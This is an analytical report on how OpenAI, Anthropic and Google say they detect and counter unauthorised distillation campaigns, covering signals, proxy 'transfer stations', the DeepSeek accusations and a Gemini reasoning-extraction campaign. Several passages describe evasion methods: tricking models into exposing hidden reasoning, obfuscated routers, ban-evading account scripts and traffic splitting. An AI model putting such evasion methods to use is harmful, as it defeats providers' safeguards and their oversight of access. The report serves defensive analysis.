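# How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google say they detect and stop distillation campaigns, 2024 to 2026

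## What a distillation campaign is and what a provider can see of it

Distillation means training one AI model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. AI companies routinely do this with their own models. Between January 2025 and September 2026, however, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each reported that outsiders were doing it to their models without permission, and OpenAI and Anthropic named Chinese companies. A distillation campaign here means a coordinated, unauthorised effort to collect a model's outputs in bulk, usually through disguised accounts, to train another model. Nearly all public knowledge of these campaigns comes from the provider, the company that runs the queried model and sells access to it, so it matters how much the provider can see. That depends on the route by which a request arrives.

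### Teacher and student

A developer whose small model writes poor code might prepare 50,000 programming tasks, send each to a stronger model (the teacher) and store the answers, perhaps running the code first and discarding whatever fails. The developer then trains the small model (the student) on the pairs of tasks and answers. For each pair, the training procedure feeds in the task and the answer so far, and adjusts the student's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so that the student gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that the teacher wrote next. This is called supervised fine-tuning. After enough pairs, the student tends to write code as the teacher would, at least on tasks that resemble those in the set. The developer never needs the teacher's own weights, which companies guard against theft.

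Authorised distillation, such as when a developer owns both models, can use the teacher's internal activations or probabilities, whereas an unauthorised outsider often gets only the outputs, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers.

Distillation has many legitimate uses, because small models cost less, answer faster and can run on a phone. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by Daniel Remler and Ben Hayum for the US think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives several examples. Black Forest Labs distilled its premium image generator into smaller models whose weights anyone can download. The Allen Institute for AI used distillation to develop its open model Olmo 3. OpenAI offers business customers tools for distilling its models into custom versions, and Google Cloud has similar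 offerings.

### What campaigns collect

CNAS distinguishes four kinds of material, and the developer in the coding example could want all of them. One is synthetic data, meaning new tasks and worked solutions, which is valuable because the supply of good internet text is finite. Another is the reasoning trace, the step-by-step text a model produces before its answer. A student model trained on these steps learns some of the method as well as the result, so providers usually hide or summarise them. A campaign can also use the teacher model to clean a dataset the developer already has by removing duplicates, junk and subtle mistakes.

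A campaign can also collect grades. In reinforcement learning, the student model attempts a problem and earns a reward if the attempt is good, so something has to judge the attempt. CNAS contrasts checking a sum, which takes no great ability, with judging whether an entire codebase has been converted into another programming language with every interconnected feature intact, which only a highly capable model can do. In a provider's logs, a campaign that collects grades presumably looks quite different from one that collects solutions, because the prompts contain the long text and the responses may be only short verdicts.

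The Frontier Model Forum groups the methods differently. Three of its five methods concern reasoning: getting a model to write its reasoning out, submitting reasoning for the model to criticise and improve, and having the model grade answers while explaining how it grades. The fourth is synthetic data. The fifth uses a discriminator, an extra model that learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's; the student then trains until the discriminator can no longer tell them apart. CNAS lists data cleaning, which the Forum omits, but not the discriminator method.

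The Forum also points out that each of these methods has benign uses, which makes detection hard. A software firm testing its own chatbot might well ask a stronger model to grade thousands of answers, and each request, viewed alone, could look just like one from a distillation campaign.

### The rules a campaign breaks

A distillation campaign is a violation when the provider has not permitted it. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI say they blocked suspicious accounts possibly linked to Deepseek* notes that most providers' terms of service, including OpenAI's, forbid using outputs to develop competing products. Google's terms forbid distilling its Gemini models without permission. Some providers also restrict where customers may be. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) states that, for national security reasons, the company offers no commercial access to its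 Claude models in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A customer who uses fraudulent credentials to get round such limits may also be committing a crime. CNAS thinks the US wire fraud statute and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act could both apply.

These breaches can occur separately. A researcher who pays for Gemini under their own name and trains a rival model on its answers breaks the terms of service, but perhaps no other rule. A programmer in Shanghai who uses Claude through a reseller to fix bugs breaks the location rule without distilling the model.

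Definitions differ on this point. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) defines model extraction as systematic probing through "legitimate access", so the Gemini researcher counts. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic reserved the term "illicit distillation" for covert, industrial-scale campaigns. CNAS's term "adversarial distillation" covers only distillation that serves a foreign adversary, or an entity under its jurisdiction or direction. Two of these organizations may therefore be counting different things when they report that distillation is growing.

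### The resellers in between

Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that Chinese labs generally reach Claude through proxy services, known in the Chinese market as "transfer stations". The customer pays the service and sends it a request. The service forwards the request to the model from one of the many accounts it controls, often through a server in Hong Kong or Singapore, and returns the reply. To the provider, the request appears to come from an account holder who may not exist or whose credentials may be stolen.

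Reselling access is an established trade with many kinds of customers. CNAS found that the top reseller of Claude access on Chinese shopping platforms had logged more than 50,000 transactions, and that one operator, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary expenses. Many of the customers want help with coding, translation or drafting, and their requests travel through the same accounts as any distillation traffic. In one network that Anthropic described, a single operator ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Spotting a proxy service therefore tells a provider only that distillation might be happening there. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an online report from another US think tank, likewise warns that the presence of a relay does not prove that every customer is distilling.

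Anthropic reported that proxy operators, who resell access to American models, often save users' exchanges with those models without the users' knowledge, and that labs buy the transcripts. A lab that gets its data this way never has to send the provider a request. The provider receives only the original users' ordinary questions, and it is hard to see how analyzing them could reveal who will later buy the answers.

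### Four kinds of signal, and who sees them

CNAS sorts the evidence of a campaign into four categories.

- **Prompt signals** concern what the requester asks for, such as reasoning traces or grades in bulk, and what the model returns.
- **Identity signals** include the account, its age, the email and billing addresses, the payment method and the API key. (An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which software sends requests to a model; the key is its password.)
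- **Network signals** show where a request comes from: its internet address, whether that address belongs to a home or a company, and whether it fits the country in which the customer registered.
- **Behavioural signals** emerge over time. They include the volume of requests, near-identical templates across many accounts, and a rapid switch to a new model when it comes out.

Three months after CNAS, the US signals intelligence, cybersecurity and federal police agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) advised American AI companies to watch much the same things. Their joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies recommends looking for anomalous "prompts, accounts, networks, and behaviors".

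A single prompt seldom shows whether it is part of a distillation campaign. OpenAI had the same problem earlier with malware and scams, where a request for a translation or a piece of code may or may not be innocent. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI's October 2025 threat report, says the company favours patterns of behaviour over isolated interactions. But seeing a pattern requires enough of the traffic, and who has that depends on the route the requests take. The table follows CNAS's account; the last three rows assume that the request ends up at the provider's own API.

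| Route to the model | Who can link the request to the customer | What the provider sees |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own API | The provider | Nearly everything in all four categories |
| A cloud platform, such as Amazon's Bedrock | The cloud company | Possibly little or nothing |
| A commercial routing service, such as OpenRouter | The routing service | The prompts; often the router's identity and network address in place of the customer's; a fragment of the behaviour |
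| Routing software that customers run themselves | Only the customer, if disguised | The prompts; identity and network, unless the customer disguises them; a fragment of the behaviour |
| A transfer station | The station's operator, in some cases | The prompts; a purchased identity; a rerouted address; behaviour mixed with that of other customers |

When a customer uses Claude through Bedrock, the request goes to Amazon, not Anthropic. Amazon promises its customers that it won't share their inputs or the model's outputs with the companies that made the models. It also has less reason than Anthropic to look for distillation, because it earns money from whichever model the customer picks, and its platform also carries models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot. Google is unusual in that it both makes Gemini and owns a cloud platform, but CNAS observes that privacy commitments and divisions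 between teams can keep even a cloud company from getting a complete view of its own traffic.

Anthropic wrote that proxy networks spread their requests across its own API and third-party cloud platforms. It did not say what share went to each, or how it counted the requests sent to the third-party platforms.

Routing services, which let an app developer reach many companies' models through one connection, create a different problem because they routinely split traffic between companies. If a customer sends a third of a campaign to OpenAI, a third to Microsoft's cloud and a third to Amazon's, each company sees only a third of it, which may be too little to stand out. CNAS adds that legal and privacy constraints keep the companies from readily pooling live signals.

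Prompts are the only signal an intermediary cannot remove, because the model must receive them to answer. Whoever runs the model can therefore always examine their content, but loses the link between one prompt and the thousands of others from the same campaign.

### Detection, attribution and enforcement

Detection means concluding that a set of requests is distillation. Attribution means concluding which organisation is behind the accounts. Enforcement is what the provider then does, such as blocking requests, banning accounts, demanding identity checks or altering outputs. A provider can do one without the others, and they rest on different evidence, though press coverage often conflates them. A provider can tell from prompts and behaviour that somebody is collecting reasoning traces on a large scale, but rarely who. To identify the organisation, it relies on payment records, network addresses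 and other account data.

Providers also differ in whether they attribute a campaign before acting on it. Google reported that its systems recognised a campaign against Gemini in real time and lowered the risk, but it named no company. (CNAS says in one place that all three providers tied campaigns to particular Chinese entities, but elsewhere it correctly notes that Google identified nobody.) OpenAI and Microsoft blocked accounts that were only "possibly linked" to DeepSeek, in The Decoder's wording. Anthropic prefers to attribute first. In its September 2026 report, it says it tries to connect proxy accounts to an organisation so that it can act against the whole operation instead of banning accounts one by one.

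Errors in detection and attribution harm different parties. When a provider flags a legitimate request as distillation (a false positive), an innocent customer loses access. A mistaken attribution publicly accuses the wrong company, even if the traffic really was distillation.

### What came out when

The first public report was Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025), published on 29 January 2025. It cited unnamed people who said that Microsoft's security researchers had noticed suspicious extraction through OpenAI's API in autumn 2024. Just over a year later, all three providers published or sent out accounts within eleven days of each other. Seetharaman and Arámburo of Reuters saw OpenAI's memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covers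 the White House memo that followed in April. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a notice on a water industry security site, gives the exact date of the joint advisory.

| Date | Issuer | Type of document | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | Bloomberg Government | Press report, unnamed sources | Suspicious traffic at OpenAI in autumn 2024 |
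| 12 February 2026 | OpenAI | Memo to a House committee | DeepSeek |
| 12 February 2026 | Google Threat Intelligence Group | Threat report | Extraction of Gemini's reasoning |
| 23 February 2026 | Anthropic | Company post | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax |
| 23 February 2026 | Frontier Model Forum | Issue brief | Methods only, no campaign |
| 23 April 2026 | White House | Memo to heads of federal agencies | Campaigns based mainly in China |
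| June 2026 | Anthropic | Letter to senators | Alibaba |
| 8 September 2026 | NSA, CISA and FBI | Government advisory | Six Chinese companies |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Threat report | Alibaba and six other companies |

All three companies also publish regular threat reports on the misuse their investigators have found and stopped, but distillation came late to these reports. OpenAI has issued them since February 2024, and said in its October 2025 edition that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks. That edition does not mention distillation, though it came out a year after the suspicious traffic. It mentions DeepSeek only because some Chinese-language phishers had asked ChatGPT how to automate their work with DeepSeek. The summary of cases in the June edition, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), includes social engineering, cyber threats, covert influence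 and deceptive job offers, but not distillation.

The memo to Congress did not immediately change the pattern. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published the same month, lists case studies on romance scams, a fake law firm scheme, the targeting of US persons and several influence operations. OpenAI's case studies normally describe the actor, behaviour, outputs and impact under separate headings, but the report has no such case study of the accusation OpenAI made to lawmakers against DeepSeek.

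Google devoted a full section of its 12 February 2026 threat report to distillation attacks, which it said had risen over the previous year. Anthropic calls its post of 23 February 2026 its "first disclosure", which implies that its 2025 threat reports contained no distillation case. By September 2026, Anthropic's threat report had a long section on the subject.

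## OpenAI and DeepSeek: from suspicious API traffic in 2024 to the 2026 memo to Congress

The oldest public case involves OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that began inside the hedge fund High-Flyer. Microsoft tipped off OpenAI in 2024, and OpenAI formally accused DeepSeek in a memo to Congress in February 2026. Over that period, OpenAI became much more certain about DeepSeek's role but published little of its evidence.

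### What Microsoft noticed

In autumn 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people extracting a large amount of data through OpenAI's API and thought they might have links to DeepSeek. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, alerted OpenAI. Bloomberg Government reported this, citing unnamed sources who said the traffic could violate OpenAI's terms of service or could mean that the group was getting around OpenAI's limits on how much data a customer can obtain.

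The sources did not explain how Microsoft noticed traffic on another company's API. OpenAI was running its services on Microsoft's Azure cloud at the time, so Microsoft may have seen unusual volumes leaving its own servers. If so, the first clue was the amount of traffic, which legitimate use could also explain. On 1 October 2024 OpenAI launched a distillation tool for API customers, one of the authorised uses that CNAS mentions, so honest customers had a new reason to request answers in bulk that autumn.

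The suspected users' location might have been a clearer sign of a breach. OpenAI had begun blocking API traffic from China in July 2024, so any use from there broke its rules, whatever the purpose. But Bloomberg's sources did not say where the users were.

The Decoder reported that the two companies had blocked some accounts with possible links to DeepSeek, but Bloomberg's story doesn't mention blocking. Neither outlet established whether the blocked accounts were the ones Microsoft had flagged.

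The news broke the week after DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step. On the Monday of the week the news broke, technology stocks tied to AI had lost almost $1 trillion in value. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" of distillation from OpenAI's models, but did not describe it. OpenAI said it was reviewing indications that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models" and promised to share more as it learned more. When Fortune (2025) asked about the evidence, OpenAI declined to give details.

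DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Bloomberg. Its own research said it had "distilled" models from R1, which meant training existing open models on R1's output. That does not show whether R1 had itself been trained on output from OpenAI's models. 404 Media's *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data OpenAI Stole* mocked OpenAI for objecting to the uncompensated use of data when it had built its own models that way. The criticism may be fair, but it has no bearing on whether the extraction took place.

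### The accusation hardens

OpenAI's first firm accusation became public in April 2025 in *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. An unnamed OpenAI executive had written to the committee about the results of an internal review. According to CyberScoop, the executive wrote that DeepSeek employees "circumvented guardrails in OpenAI's models to extract reasoning outputs". CTech quotes the executive as adding that such outputs can speed up the development of advanced reasoning at lower cost.

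In the letter, OpenAI went well beyond the January statement by identifying the material as reasoning and the people responsible as DeepSeek employees. The timing is plausible, because OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in September 2024, just before or during the period of suspicious traffic. But nobody has publicly connected the letter's findings to the accounts Microsoft noticed.

The committee concluded that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. It had met US AI industry leaders and, on this point, seems to have relied largely on what they and OpenAI told it, so its conclusion is not really independent evidence.

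Yusuf Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a US think tank, claimed in testimony to the same committee that independent reporting had corroborated the charge (*China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, 2026). The two articles he cites are weak support, because one covers OpenAI's own inquiry and the other covers Sacks's remark. Mahmood also points out that V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, often identified itself as ChatGPT. This is suggestive, but by 2024 the web contained a lot of text written by ChatGPT, and a model trained on scraped pages could learn to do this without DeepSeek sending any requests to OpenAI.

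Public descriptions of how much DeepSeek took are hard to reconcile. Bloomberg's sources described a large amount of data. Industry leaders told the House committee that DeepSeek employees had used aliases and international banking channels to buy "dozens" of accounts, but these were for leading US models in general, not specifically OpenAI's. Mahmood thinks DeepSeek's researchers probably used a few accounts to create a few thousand samples.

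By a rough calculation, Mahmood's 5,000 samples would equal only about 1 to 2 per cent of R1's supervised fine-tuning data. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that data at 6.4 billion tokens. Estimates for other campaigns by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI imply 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which would put 5,000 samples at 50 to 125 million tokens. A few thousand good examples can still help a model at the start of its reasoning training. But either the autumn traffic went far beyond those samples, or the "large amount" was fairly modest by the standards of model training.

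### The memo of 12 February 2026

OpenAI had begun raising the matter privately soon after R1 came out, according to Taipei Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report on the memo. OpenAI sent the memo, *Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI*, to the same House committee. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' work and said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting past its defences.

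OpenAI's most specific claims concern DeepSeek's staff. According to Seetharaman and Arámburo, OpenAI said it had observed accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" developing ways around its access restrictions. It said these users reached the models through "obfuscated third-party routers", intermediaries that hide where a request comes from. OpenAI also wrote that DeepSeek employees had developed code to collect the outputs of US models automatically.

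Accounts linked to DeepSeek employees do not by themselves show that the company ran a campaign, since an engineer might test a rival's model out of curiosity or to compare it with their own. Disguised routing and purpose-built collection code make that innocent explanation less likely, and together they are the best reason to think that DeepSeek organised the activity. Still, the accusation depends on the link between the accounts and the employees, and OpenAI did not explain how it established that link. Bloomberg described the link more cautiously than Reuters did. In Bloomberg's story, which NDTV carried as *OpenAI says Chinese rival DeepSeek distilled US AI models*, an internal review only "suggests" it.

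Ordinary request logs would not normally support the claim about code. The timing and format of requests can reveal that a script is sending them, but not who wrote it. OpenAI may have had other evidence, such as a ChatGPT conversation in which a DeepSeek engineer asked for help with the script. This example is speculation, and an outsider has to take much of OpenAI's claim on trust.

OpenAI also described networks of unauthorised resellers. A court case gives some independent evidence that such networks exist, though not that DeepSeek used them. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen credentials for OpenAI models on Azure. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. Their customers, however, wanted to make sexual deepfakes. CNAS cites the case to show how widely such operations spread and how limited enforcement against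 them is.

The memo also targeted organisations other than DeepSeek. Mahmood quotes OpenAI as having seen activity consistent with distillation from "several major Chinese LLM providers" and some university research labs. The evidence against them sounds weaker than the evidence against DeepSeek. According to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026), OpenAI claimed that these organisations used its models in ways that would be "highly beneficial" for creating competing models through distillation, which does not establish that anyone trained on the outputs.

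OpenAI wrote that most of the activity came from China and that some occasionally came from Russia. This split may be inaccurate, because the memo is partly about people who disguise where they are. OpenAI can assign a country only to traffic whose origin it has identified, so a group that hid its location well would either be missing from the count or appear under the wrong country.

OpenAI also said that distillers had moved beyond collecting answers to train on. It described "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" that also use its models to filter datasets and simulate human graders' feedback. This makes output volume a poorer guide to damage, since a few hundred thousand short grades could steer a student model's training while using far fewer output tokens than the same number of worked solutions.

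### The defences OpenAI describes

The fullest public summary of OpenAI's detection system came five months after the memo. At a press briefing in July 2026, mostly about new voice features, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that the company had systems to prevent distillation and had outlined them in its February letter to Congress. As Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* reports, OpenAI combines machine learning with human review to look for three warning signs:

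- users scoring the models' responses
- attempts to extract reasoning
- the generation of large amounts of synthetic data

All three signs concern what a user asks for and how much. That makes sense because routers and resellers cannot disguise the prompt. The system must also distinguish distillation campaigns from benign requests of the same kind, including those from users of OpenAI's own distillation tool, who generate synthetic data by design. The human reviewers presumably handle such cases, though OpenAI has not said how many they review or how they decide. Semafor's list of signs does not include data filtering, which OpenAI described in the memo.

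Another defence is to hide the reasoning trace, but CNAS notes that users can still trick models into revealing it. An OpenAI executive's 2025 letter had already described DeepSeek employees getting past guardrails to obtain these traces.

OpenAI conceded in the memo that the defences have limits. It described evasion methods that evolved in response to new protections, and called the Chinese distillation trade a "maturing ecosystem". Bloomberg's reporters concluded from its account of persistent activity that OpenAI's efforts to block distillation had "failed to eliminate the problem". Mahmood, drawing on the memo, adds that enforcement is also difficult because companies want to keep permitting legitimate distillation. OpenAI also asked the government to work with industry on norms and best practices for distillation defences.

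If distillers changed their methods after OpenAI introduced a protection, the protection probably hindered them. But OpenAI could observe only the new methods it detected, so the evidence is compatible with either a large drop in distillation or almost no drop.

### Missing numbers

Readers have few figures for judging these claims, and OpenAI's memo probably gives no count of exchanges, prompts or accounts. CNAS and Mahmood both drew on the memo, but they took their numbers for recent campaigns from Anthropic and Google. CNAS refers to "partial figures" from all three companies but prints none from OpenAI. Both wanted to show that distillation was happening on a large scale, so they would very likely have used a count from OpenAI if the memo had included one.

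| What an outsider would want to know | What is public about OpenAI's case |
|---|---|
| Number of accounts | "Dozens", across leading US models, according to industry leaders in 2025 |
| Number of requests | No count; only a "large amount of data", from Bloomberg Government's unnamed sources |
| Number of bans | No count; The Decoder reported some blocked accounts |
| Dates of detection | Autumn 2024 for the first traffic; no comparable date for the activity in the memo |
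| How the classifier works | Three warning signs and human review, according to Semafor; no threshold, recall or false positive rate |

OpenAI has a decent reason to keep some of this private. CNAS wants companies to share more with one another but advises against publishing detection methods in detail, because distillers could use them as a guide. That argument is strong for a classifier's thresholds but much weaker for a count of last year's bans, since a distiller would learn little from the count that it couldn't learn from its own banned accounts.

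Later disclosures have filled few of these gaps. According to ASIS International, a professional body for security managers, executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had also told the House Foreign Affairs Committee by April 2026 that they had detected distillation from China on their platforms. In July, Brockman explained what OpenAI looks for but not how much it had found. In September, three US agencies named DeepSeek in their joint advisory, and eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT among the models the six Chinese companies had targeted. DeepSeek also appears in Anthropic's February 2026 account of campaigns against Claude. This makes OpenAI's accusation more believable but cannot confirm what happened on OpenAI's own systems.

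### Lawful customers from Chinese groups

Even a full set of figures from OpenAI would be hard to compare with Anthropic's, because the two companies have different rules about who can be a customer. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that OpenAI and Google lawfully serve Singapore subsidiaries of Chinese groups. Anthropic refuses to serve subsidiaries of Chinese companies, wherever they are based.

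US export law largely leaves the decision on such sales to each provider. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, does not currently treat answers from a model's API as a controlled item. Even if the bureau put a Chinese company on its Entity List, the main US trade blacklist, American providers might still be allowed to process that company's API requests.

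Suppose that Singapore subsidiaries of Chinese groups hold 1,000 accounts with a provider, and that programmers use 950 of them for their work while the other 50 collect training data for the parent company. Anthropic's policy would prohibit all 1,000, and the provider could establish the violations from ownership alone. A policy like OpenAI's would prohibit only the 50, under its rule against building competing models, and to find them the provider would have to work out what the customer intends to do with the answers. A provider with Anthropic's policy would therefore count 20 times as many improper accounts, even though the amount of distillation is the same.

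The more open policy helps detection in one way. A subsidiary that can sign up under its own name has less reason to use a reseller, so the provider knows who the customer is and can watch the account over time. But a genuine name and a working company card remove the signs of fraud that might have prompted a closer look. A subsidiary could also pass the answers from its everyday work to the parent's training team later, and OpenAI would not see the transfer.

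Purpose is also a weak basis for the ban on building competing products, which companies have seldom applied. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* calls distillation through commercial APIs a grey area because the ban has "largely gone unenforced". It identifies only one prominent case before the recent Chinese ones in which a provider restricted corporate accounts. It also describes developers who use a specialised model to generate a large dataset and then train a new model on it, often from scratch. If GPT's outputs helped to make the specialised model, it is debatable whether the final model counts as distilled from GPT, and OpenAI's logs would cover only the requests to GPT.

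CNAS has proposed an executive order that would let the US government bar US providers from serving designated Chinese developers. It has also proposed a law giving the Commerce Department explicit authority over remote access through APIs. If a ban covered the Singapore subsidiaries, all 1,000 accounts in the example would become improper at OpenAI too, including the 950 whose users only wanted help with their code.

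## Google and the 100,000-prompt campaign against Gemini's reasoning

In its threat report of 12 February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini but did not say who had sent them, whereas OpenAI named a company but published no count of its requests. This is the only distillation campaign that Google describes individually in the report, and it does so in a few sentences and a three-row table. By December 2026, press reports suggested that Gemini had become a much more popular target.

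### What the prompts suggest about intent

Google typically shows users only a summary of Gemini's reasoning trace. According to Google, the people behind this campaign wanted the full trace. The Frontier Model Forum uses grading as an example of why a full trace is more useful to a distiller than an answer alone. The reasoning behind a score shows the model's criteria, how it identifies errors and how it weighs different factors, none of which a distiller can learn from the score alone.

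The sender almost certainly used software to submit 100,000 prompts, but many honest customers also use software. Google gave neither the dates of the campaign nor the number of accounts, so the rate is unknown. The prompts would average about 270 a day over a year, which a small firm's customer service bot could generate, or more than one a second over a single day. The total would be useful for training, since it is 20 times the 5,000 samples in the rough calculation about DeepSeek. The real number may be higher, because Google counted only the prompts it "identified".

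Google also published a fragment of the instructions in the prompts. It concerns the language of Gemini's reasoning, which the sender wanted to match the language of the question. An honest developer in Seoul might want the same thing, because an app that displays reasoning summaries to Korean customers should display them in Korean. A distiller would want it for a different reason. A student trained on Korean questions paired with English reasoning will tend to reason in English, so a lab that wants a model to reason in Korean needs Korean traces. (Korean is only an example here, as Google did not name the languages.)

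The fragment contains no request for Gemini to reveal anything hidden, but Google cut the words before it, which may have included a request for the full trace. Google also did not say how many of the 100,000 prompts contained the instruction. If nearly all of them did, they probably came from one operator using a template.

Google says the wide variety of tasks in the prompts "suggests an attempt" to replicate Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. Companies that use a model for their work mostly ask about that work, so an insurer's prompts will mostly concern claims and policies. Someone building a training set for general reasoning needs examples of many different kinds of tasks.

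A public chatbot built on Gemini would also receive questions on all kinds of subjects, though, and its developer might well attach the same language instruction to each one. Its traffic should still contain many more follow-up questions, typing errors and repeated popular questions than a prepared set of training questions would. Google presumably checked for these differences, but it published nothing about them. The combination of volume, instruction and breadth makes distillation the most likely explanation, but this is an inference from the prompts, since Google did not report finding a model trained on the answers.

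### What "in real time" could mean

Google wrote that its systems recognised the attack "in real time", "lowered the risk" and protected "internal reasoning traces". Some press coverage was more definite. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reported that the systems had "automatically counteracted" the prompts. Google's wording leaves open the possibility that some traces got out, and it did not say whether any did or how many.

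To test the claim, an outsider would need to know how fast the prompts arrived, how many Gemini had answered before the defence took effect, how many of those answers contained the full reasoning, and how much leaked afterwards. Suppose, hypothetically, that the sender submitted ten prompts a second, which would make the whole campaign last just under three hours, and that half of all undefended answers exposed a full trace. A ten-minute delay in the defence would then expose 3,000 traces.

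| Delay before the defence took effect | Prompts already answered | Full traces exposed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 5 minutes | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| 1 hour | 36,000 | 18,000 |

A security team could fairly call a five-minute response real time. Yet 1,500 good traces might be enough to help a model starting its reasoning training. At one prompt a minute, the same delay would expose two or three traces.

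The size of the campaign is a little puzzling, because most senders would have stopped or tried something else if the first few hundred prompts had visibly failed. One explanation is that Gemini kept replying with its usual summaries, and the sender took a long time to notice the defence or didn't mind. Another is that some of the prompts worked. Google's claim to have protected the reasoning traces supports the first explanation, but nothing it published rules out partial success.

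Even if Google fully protected the reasoning traces, the sender may still have obtained useful data. Google did not say that Gemini refused to answer. If Gemini answered all 100,000 questions and withheld only its full reasoning, the sender got 100,000 answers from a leading model, in several languages and on many subjects, which a developer could use as ordinary synthetic data.

It is also unclear whether Google banned anyone. Android Authority, which credits NBC News, reported that Google had blocked the associated accounts. Google mentions no bans in the case study, although it makes a general statement at the start of the report that it disables bad actors' accounts and projects. It is explicit about such steps elsewhere in the report, saying, for example, that it acted against all identified accounts connected with Xanthorox, an underground hacking service that secretly ran on Gemini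 and other commercial models. Google may have given NBC News a detail that it left out of the report, or a reporter may have applied the general statement to this case.

### Spoiling the data

Google says it has real-time defences that "can degrade student model performance", meaning they can make Gemini's outputs worse to learn from. It does not explain how, but such defences can work because a student imitates whatever the teacher wrote. If a provider keeps the final answer correct but removes important steps from the reasoning, a human reader may hardly notice, while a student trained on thousands of such examples learns to state conclusions without working them out.

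Google already does some of this to every user by summarising the reasoning, and it may have meant nothing more. It may instead have meant that it alters output specifically for suspected distillers. That would be more aggressive and would make false positives more harmful, because a customer whom Google wrongly flagged would get poorer output without knowing why.

Spoiling a distiller's data appeals to Google because the distiller may not notice. A banned customer knows at once and can open another account, but one who receives spoiled data may pay for all of it and discover the problem only after training. However, the NSA, CISA and FBI reported in September 2026 that Chinese companies use sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

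Google could measure the defence's effect by training one copy of a small model on ordinary Gemini outputs and another on defended outputs, then comparing their scores. Its report includes no such result, and Google does not say that it used the defence against the 100,000-prompt campaign. It describes the defence in a general passage on mitigations, separately from the case study.

### Whom Google blames

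Google blamed the extraction attempts it saw on "private sector entities all over the world" and on researchers who wanted to clone its technology, but it named none of them. In *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026), a short post announcing the report, Google called such extraction "a type of corporate espionage".

Google also said that during 2025 it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by the groups it tracks for running influence campaigns or by those it tracks as advanced persistent threats (APTs), which are skilled and persistent hacking groups that usually work for governments.

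Google's report does not link the extraction to any country, but several news stories said it did. ARY News' *Hackers flooding Gemini AI with prompts to copy model capabilities* (2026) reported that Google attributed the rise to adversaries in countries such as China, Russia and North Korea. Shein (2026), in *Hackers Try to Clone Google's Gemini With 100,000+ AI Probes*, wrote that Google had tied the activity to actors in particular countries. The mistake probably comes from the rest of the report, much of which is about hackers backed by North Korea, Iran, China and Russia. Those hackers used Gemini to research targets, write phishing messages and fix code, and Google did not accuse them of distillation.

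Google's description would still fit a private AI company in China as well as one in any other country, and Google's statement about hacking groups covers only those it tracks. The joint advisory of September 2026 lists Gemini among the models that six Chinese companies had targeted, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Its executive summary does not specify which of the six queried Gemini, so it does not help identify who sent these 100,000 prompts. The languages in the prompts might have been a clue, but Google did not disclose them.

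Google had less need than OpenAI to name a culprit. OpenAI was writing to lawmakers about a foreign competitor, whereas Google said it wanted to raise awareness among organisations that build or operate their own models. Google said the attacks were concentrated on the frontier labs for now, but that it expected them to spread as other companies opened their models to customers. A commercial rival might, in Google's example, try to copy a model tuned for financial analysis. A short example and some advice to monitor API traffic may have been enough for that audience, but they are not enough to check whether Google's defences worked.

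### Google's other threat reports

Google's previous AI threat report, in November 2025, focused on malware that used AI to change its own behaviour while running, and on state-backed hackers who used Gemini at every stage of an attack. Distillation was the first subject in its next report, three months later.

The next edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's report, published on 11 May 2026, had no section on distillation and no new figures for it, so it is unclear whether the rise Google reported in February continued. The size of that rise is also unclear, because Google called the attacks "frequent" but never gave a total.

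The May edition does, however, describe how people disguise their access to AI models. Google reported that hacking groups linked to China pooled accounts at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI behind a single relay. One group had tried to use a publicly available script that automatically registers premium accounts, gets through the identity checks and then immediately cancels them. Google noted that such tools protect their users against bans because a new account is always available. It advised providers to build detection signals from the network data of services that bundle many accounts.

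Google did not accuse the hacking groups in these examples of distillation. But a distiller could use the same tools, which look much like the ones behind the transfer stations Anthropic described.

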